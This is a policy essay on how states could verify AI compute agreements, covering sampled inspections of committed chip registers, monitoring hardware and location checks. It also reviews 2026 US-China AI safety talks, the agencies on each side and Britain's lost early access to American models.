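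The inspectors now pick 100 racks at random. For each one, the counterpart reveals the entry, its random number and the few intermediate codes needed to recompute the commitment. If the result matches the code on the slip, the entry was on the original list. The inspectors then go to the rack, count the chips and read the serial numbers. They learn nothing about the contents of the other 900 entries.

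The counterpart has to hand over the commitment before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could correct the 100 entries that inspectors were about to see and leave the rest wrong. Both sides also need to trust the draw, so each could contribute part of the random number that selects the racks.

If D of the N racks are misdeclared and inspectors check n different racks, the chance that they find at least one misdeclared rack is

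P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example N is 1,000, D is 20 and n is 100. The first misdeclared rack has a 900 in 1,000 chance of staying out of the sample. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on down to 881 in 981 for the twentieth. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives 0.119, so the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

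| Misdeclared racks out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 50 checks | With 100 checks | With 200 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If each rack holds 72 chips, 20 racks hold 1,440, so random checks are good at catching a false declaration of that size and poor at catching one of 144 chips (two racks). The figures assume that an inspector who checks a misdeclared rack will notice the problem. That is reasonable if a chip is missing or a serial number is wrong, but less so if the declared owner is false.

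Repeating the checks makes inspectors more likely to catch a false entry, but each visit also reveals more of the register. If the same 20 racks stayed misdeclared and inspectors drew a fresh sample of 100 the next month, they would have an almost 99 per cent chance of finding at least one over the two visits. After twelve monthly samples, they would have seen about 72 per cent of the racks. A government that wanted to keep most of its register secret for years would have to accept fewer visits or smaller samples, and its rival would have to accept a lower chance of catching a false entry.

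### What the sample leaves open

The commitment covers only what the counterpart wrote down. Inside a declared building, inspectors can check for omissions by picking a rack and asking for its entry. For buildings elsewhere, Philippe and colleagues laid a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea and gave every point an entry, nearly all of them empty. If American intelligence suspected a certain valley, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about the other points. An empty entry would lead to a special inspection. The same grid would work for data centres, but only if someone already suspected the right location.

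That is difficult for AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined. Cryptography would help little with that first search, which would still depend on intelligence and a domestic authority's legal powers.

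A correct register also does not show what the chips computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could use this evidence to check whether the declared jobs account for the cluster's activity. They would need a separate test to decide whether the rules allowed those jobs. The method also does not detect hidden clusters.

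Foreign inspectors would learn less from cruder measurements, such as power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used such readings to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who want to mislead it, and a treaty would have to plan for them.

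If no other method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues propose that the owner switch off the chips and let inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the owner's work, but it is expensive, and a government would probably not accept it for chips its armed forces use every day. The draft treaty allows different methods at different sites, depending partly on how sensitive each site is for national security.

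A host government will worry that the inspectors' sensors are also listening devices, while the inspectors will worry that the host has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues propose using simple devices with published designs, the same for every country, and having both sides take apart a random sample. The host could also limit how much data a device may send. These precautions are harder to apply to the AI chips themselves, which are too complex to examine fully and come from companies that one side may distrust. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in some security features of its own and a competitor's chips.

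Designers of monitoring equipment should probably aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard, which the IAEA's seals already meet. If inspectors found a broken seal, they would know which racks to examine, and the host would have to explain the break. The standard suits a treaty well because a government that breaks into its own monitoring equipment has to do so at many sites, and a mark left at any one of them would be enough for inspectors to notice.

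### What works with existing hardware

The researchers broadly agree on which tools inspectors could use soon. They differ more on how long the rest would take.

| Tool | State of development | Time estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits, chip counts and security cameras | Ready, if the host admits inspectors | Immediate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
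| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Other fields already use them | Relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| National chip register | Needs engineering but no basic research | No estimate |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Software versions need engineering; tamper-resistant ones need research | The near future for software versions |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Need design, testing and installation | Perhaps several months, according to Harack and colleagues; under two years to design and test one version, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
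| New meters inside the chip | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Commitments need no new hardware because any computer can run the existing hash functions. A counterpart that already has a good register could therefore add a commitment within weeks, but building the register takes longer.

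Remote location checks would suit a government that wants to reveal very little. A server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometres away. The inspectors learn that the chip is still in the right region, but they don't learn its address. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check works only if the chip's secret key is safe, because anyone with a copy could answer from elsewhere.

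The sources disagree most about "confidential computing", a feature of some AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think verification could start quickly because leading chips already have the feature. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break today's versions, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says a version fit for a treaty still needs research. The disagreement is largely about who the attacker would be. Chip makers designed the feature to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company. In an AI agreement, the attacker might be the government that owned the building, which could take the chips apart.

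Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, similarly found that most methods needed years of research. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, at the research stage. That rating is one engineer's reading of published work. Companies or intelligence agencies may be further along, but the five years of serious effort seem to have barely begun.

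Installation would also take time. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements could require a device for every chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The site with 1,000 racks of 72 chips would need 1,000 devices at one per rack, compared with 72,000 at one per chip.

For the next few years, most of the verification tools that work will require foreign inspectors to enter the facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents this as an advantage, arguing that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, but it is a bad trade-off for a government worried about secrecy. An agreement signed soon would rely on escorts, screens and sealed rooms, and on a national counterpart that knows how to use them.

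### What still needs a national body

These methods would weaken one argument against an export-control agency. If BIS held a register of American racks, it could prove to China what the register contained without handing it over. Its officials would then have less information to withhold deliberately or leak through carelessness. The same would be true of a compute authority or any other agency, so the choice of agency would matter less on this point.

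China would still fear that treaty data would help enforce export bans. In the earlier example, China declared 50,000 chips, of which 3,000 had reached it in breach of American rules. A random check of one chip in ten would still show American inspectors about 300 smuggled chips, and a single serial number may be enough to start tracing a seller. A neutral data centre could compare China's list with the makers' shipping records and report only how many chips failed to match. Nobody has built such a centre, and until someone does, China would want a legal ban on using the data for enforcement.

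Random checks also make accurate records more important. An honest counterpart with 20 clerical errors among its 1,000 entries has the same 88 per cent chance of failing as a dishonest one with 20 false entries. Cutting the errors to two lowers that chance to 19 per cent. Data centres often replace chips and move racks, so the counterpart would need staff to visit the sites, correct the entries and issue a new commitment on an agreed date. It would also have to keep the random numbers safe. Without them it could not prove what an entry had contained, and inspectors might suspect it of hiding something.

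Code cannot oblige a company to report its chips or admit inspectors, so the counterpart would still need legal power to do this, and to make operators accept sensors and hand over code for a test in a trusted cluster. Whistleblower programmes need similar legal backing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. In many companies, this would breach an employee's contract unless the law allowed it. If inspectors could not verify a hall of chips, someone would need the authority to order the owner to switch it off.

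The counterpart also needs engineers who can argue with the inspectors. If a rack did not match its register entry, they would decide how much more to reveal to settle the question. They would also examine the monitoring devices before anyone installed them, and help design a neutral data centre with the other side's experts. If those experts were Chinese, some technical discussions would probably require export licences, so BIS would have a say even if another agency ran the register.

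## Government contacts on AI safety in 2026: the United States, China and Britain

The United States and China have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI compute, so neither has had to choose a national counterpart. But in 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The officials who run these contacts are the closest thing to counterparts today, and the two who lead them are trade negotiators.

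### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended when the administration in Washington changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides, attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who were generalists from the foreign ministries and the White House and lacked the technical knowledge and authority to deal with advanced models. A new president might have ended the talks anyway, but a standing technical group, like the one Brazil and Argentina had in the 1980s, would have left working contacts behind.

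Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as an outcome of the summit, but the US government at first made no statement about it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for twelve hours in New York. Bessent said they had "formalized" the dialogue and would reconvene in Shenzhen in two months, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

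Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* noted that he did not explain how it would work. The timing was awkward because, twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which China denied.

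Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that each government announced the channel. Officials have since told reporters more than either government has put in writing.

| Subject | What the governments put in writing | What officials and people briefed on the talks told the press |
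| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | The two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November | Bessent expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release |
| Incident channel | The two sides will set one up | It was not yet working shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and senior officials mostly contacted one another directly |
| Military AI | Nothing in the written statements after Shenzhen | Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision |

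The September statements matched closely, except on what to call the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and says that the two countries agreed to use that term. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement still used "AI".

The missing details matter more than the name. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and saw no clear way for one government to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Someone would have to get the AI company's logs quickly and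 be ready to discuss them with a foreign government, which is much the same work as explaining missing chips to an inspector.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that the United States and China had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the incident channel was still not operational, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA.

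Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The more specific understanding about military decisions comes from Bessent's description on CNBC the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would need to know how each country's armed forces approve an attack, which they could not learn by counting chips and which neither government is likely to show them.

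Neither account of the meeting mentioned that the incident channel had started work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who leads for the United States

The Treasury leads mostly because of Bessent himself. Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue, and according to Asia Society, he has a long-standing interest in the subject. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and his staff is small. His natural partner is He Lifeng, who oversees finance, domestic commerce and China's trade negotiations with the United States.

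One argument for keeping treaty data from BIS was that the bureau's main job is to deny chips to China. The Treasury has the same conflict of interest. It helped write the November rule on renting chips abroad, which BIS released three days before the Shenzhen meeting and two Chinese ministries opposed. In the CNBC interview about the military understanding, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So although BIS does not lead the safety talks, the American government has not separated them from its chip controls.

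Bessent's department could negotiate an agreement but would need others to carry it out. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the agencies that know how to test advanced models are not the ones that can give orders. The best-known testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five leading companies let CAISI evaluate their models under voluntary arrangements. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

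The Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, has tried to become the lead agency for advanced models. Neither keeps a register of chips as part of this work, so neither could complete a declaration about compute without a new mandate.

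On 12 June the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, used export controls to block foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone. The department lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), but Mythos returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. Such an order would presumably stop a foreign inspector from testing a model, even in the company's own office. An agreement that covered models would need to exempt inspectors from export rules, whichever agency hosted them.

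### What the United States could report

A warning to China would have to start with information from a company. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to inform regulators and sets no deadlines.

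In October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Delo notes that the task force is not a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report one. The United States could promise in good faith to warn China and then fail to because nobody had told the White House.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American research group the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a fuller arrangement, with a coordinating group and several subgroups, each with a designated lead agency. It adapts the format of the two countries' regular military talks on encounters at sea. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and companies would take part, and the two sides would review incidents together afterwards. Naming a lead agency for each subject would answer Wu's question about who the contact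 would be on each side, and a government could name these agencies well before it had a new regulator.

### Which Chinese body could be the counterpart

China has strong powers over its technology companies but divides those powers among many agencies. Asia Society finds no single body that both specialises in the risks of advanced models and has authority across the government. Four existing bodies could do part of a counterpart's work on compute.

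| Body | What it already oversees | What it would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | AI services offered to the public, including their training data and algorithms | A general mandate over chips, or over models that a company uses only in-house |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Technical standards, computing infrastructure and the telecoms industry | Authority over military and intelligence computing |
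| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission | Plans for data centres and the chip supply chain | Technical staff to evaluate models |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and other trade measures | Authority over data centres inside China |

The CAC has the most developed powers over AI. Companies must file generative AI services with it, and developers of the underlying large models must pass security assessments. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect a model's data and algorithms, including how the company prepared the training data. These duties apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China. Releasing a model for others to download may not count as a service, and a company that trained a model only for its own researchers would probably fall outside the rules too. Chinese guidance also asks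 developers to check safety during training, but it isn't legally binding and gives no outside evaluator a right to stay in the laboratory.

A chip register would suit MIIT better. Companies that sell data-centre services in China need a telecoms licence from the ministry or its provincial offices, so MIIT already has a list of commercial operators to start from. Companies that build data centres only for themselves would be harder to cover. MIIT also houses the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in China, so it has some experience of international inspections of private industry.

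The NDRC has more political weight. It plans data-centre construction across the country, and one of its offices reportedly coordinates work on semiconductors and computing infrastructure. According to Delo, the government has sent staff from the NDRC and the CAC into Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Despite this influence, the NDRC might struggle to compile an accurate inventory of chips. The National Data Administration, which sits under it, reportedly met resistance from companies when it tried to list the data they own.

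China's Ministry of Commerce hosts American end-use checks, so it is used to arranging visits by officials from a rival government. It knows much less about what happens inside data centres, and higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. The foreign ministry, which represents China in international AI talks, has even less power to direct other agencies.

China would probably have to split the work between ministries, as the United States splits chemical inspections between agencies. The foreign ministry could deal with the international body while MIIT collected the records and took inspectors to the sites. Like BIS, neither ministry could open a military data centre to inspectors on its own authority. Asia Society notes that the Chinese armed forces follow AI through a separate chain of command.

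China has no single equivalent of CAISI for model testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts unveiled in February 2025, is a network of universities and institutes. Some members test models, but the network itself does not, and it has no power to demand a model from a company.

### What Chinese law says about disclosure abroad

Chinese law would also limit what any of these bodies, or the companies they regulate, could tell a foreign inspector. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It also requires the Chinese authorities to handle those bodies' requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An international inspectorate might not count as a law-enforcement body, but a cautious Chinese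 company would ask its government before sharing anything with it.

Data that the government classes as "important" must pass a CAC security assessment before it leaves the country. The CAC would therefore have a say over the chip register even if MIIT kept it.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets about the economy, science and technology as well as defence. Officials could plausibly treat the total number of advanced chips in the country as a state secret.

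Like the American laws, these make secrecy the default and allow official exceptions. A Chinese national counterpart would need clear authority to approve disclosures on its own, at least for the items listed in the agreement. Otherwise, each serial number an inspector asked for could require a new request to the CAC or the secrecy authorities, and inspectors would find it hard to tell a delay of several weeks from a refusal.

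### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western AI scientists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the United States and China could turn general goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

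The names suggest three approaches: people examining what companies do, technical proofs that a company has kept a rule, and checks built into chips and data centres. If so, each would need something different from the national authorities. Human oversight would require access to companies, which the CAC already has some power to demand and CAISI has to request. Technical proofs would require someone to make reluctant companies produce them. Infrastructure checks would require knowing where the chips are, which MIIT or the NDRC could probably establish sooner than any American agency with its present powers.

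Shih and colleagues say that the approaches vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with "relevant public authorities" and industry. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. Export controls could also hinder that research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes that can test models, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, and Asia Society expects the listing to make its participation awkward.

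Even so, the paper is evidence that experts from the two countries can agree on a list of methods to study. Their governments have not agreed on such a list. The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up is for exchanging views, and neither government has said it will discuss inspections.

### Britain and the models it could not test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests advanced models before their public release, but in September 2026 it lost early access to several American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models, reportedly also without giving the institute early access.

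The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director apparently asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays a report by Politico. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

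The institute had tested another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release earlier that month. This may be consistent with the official's account if American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra. In that case, the policy was to let the United States review models first, but it still kept an ally from testing other models before their public release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

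The companies and models were the same for both sets of testers, but one set worked for a foreign government. The Office of the National Cyber Director has no export-control mission, so the case is weak evidence that export-control agencies are the main obstacle to sharing. The US government then apparently changed its position without creating an agency or passing a law. If an ally with an experienced testing body needed a minister to lobby for renewed access, Chinese inspectors could hardly rely on an informal arrangement.

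The comparison is limited because an unreleased model is much more sensitive than a count of chips, and American officials might have shared a list of data centres with Britain without hesitation. AISI was also acting as a foreign inspector in this dispute, rather than as Britain's national counterpart, so stronger powers over British companies would not have given it access to OpenAI or Anthropic. British developers released only one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Delo.

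The dispute also suggests that any agreement on models should set a deadline for giving inspectors access. A host government will want to examine a powerful new model before foreigners do, and without a deadline the inspectors may receive it only after release. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid this delay by requiring foreign inspectors to approve a large training run before it starts, but a government that would not let Britain test a finished model would probably resist that even more.

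Allies have cooperated more easily when the aim is to protect technology. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States, Britain and eight other countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration gives its members a reason to share information about chips, but China is likely to see this as directed against it.

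### Calls for an international body

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of major security incidents, which it would eventually make public. While governments work on formal rules, the scientists want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, initially keeping the models off outside networks and under independent oversight.

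The registry would face the same difficulty as the US-China incident channel, because each country would need its own reporting law and an agency to enforce it. The reported proposal calls on governments to build an oversight regime but does not specify which national agency should collect the reports.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed a broader international agency that would set standards and coordinate a response when a system became dangerously capable. Their plan also includes common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, and independent evaluations. The agency would face opposition from Trump, who told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Britain, which plans to make AI standards the main subject of its G20 presidency, may meet the same resistance.

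A former chief of staff at the OECD, writing in IPS Journal, supports the Finnish-Norwegian proposal but asks who would represent each country. She compares the proposal with the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries write common standards. She argues that the committee works because its members have roughly the same jobs at home. AI has no such group of officials. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she says those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

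This is a good argument for giving some agency in each country real powers over AI companies, and officials would understand one another more easily if their agencies did similar jobs. But she also praises the OECD's work against bribery, which lets countries use different legal systems as long as they get comparable results. An AI agreement could do the same. China could send its industry ministry and the United States could send BIS, provided that each agency could make its own country's companies report and admit inspectors.
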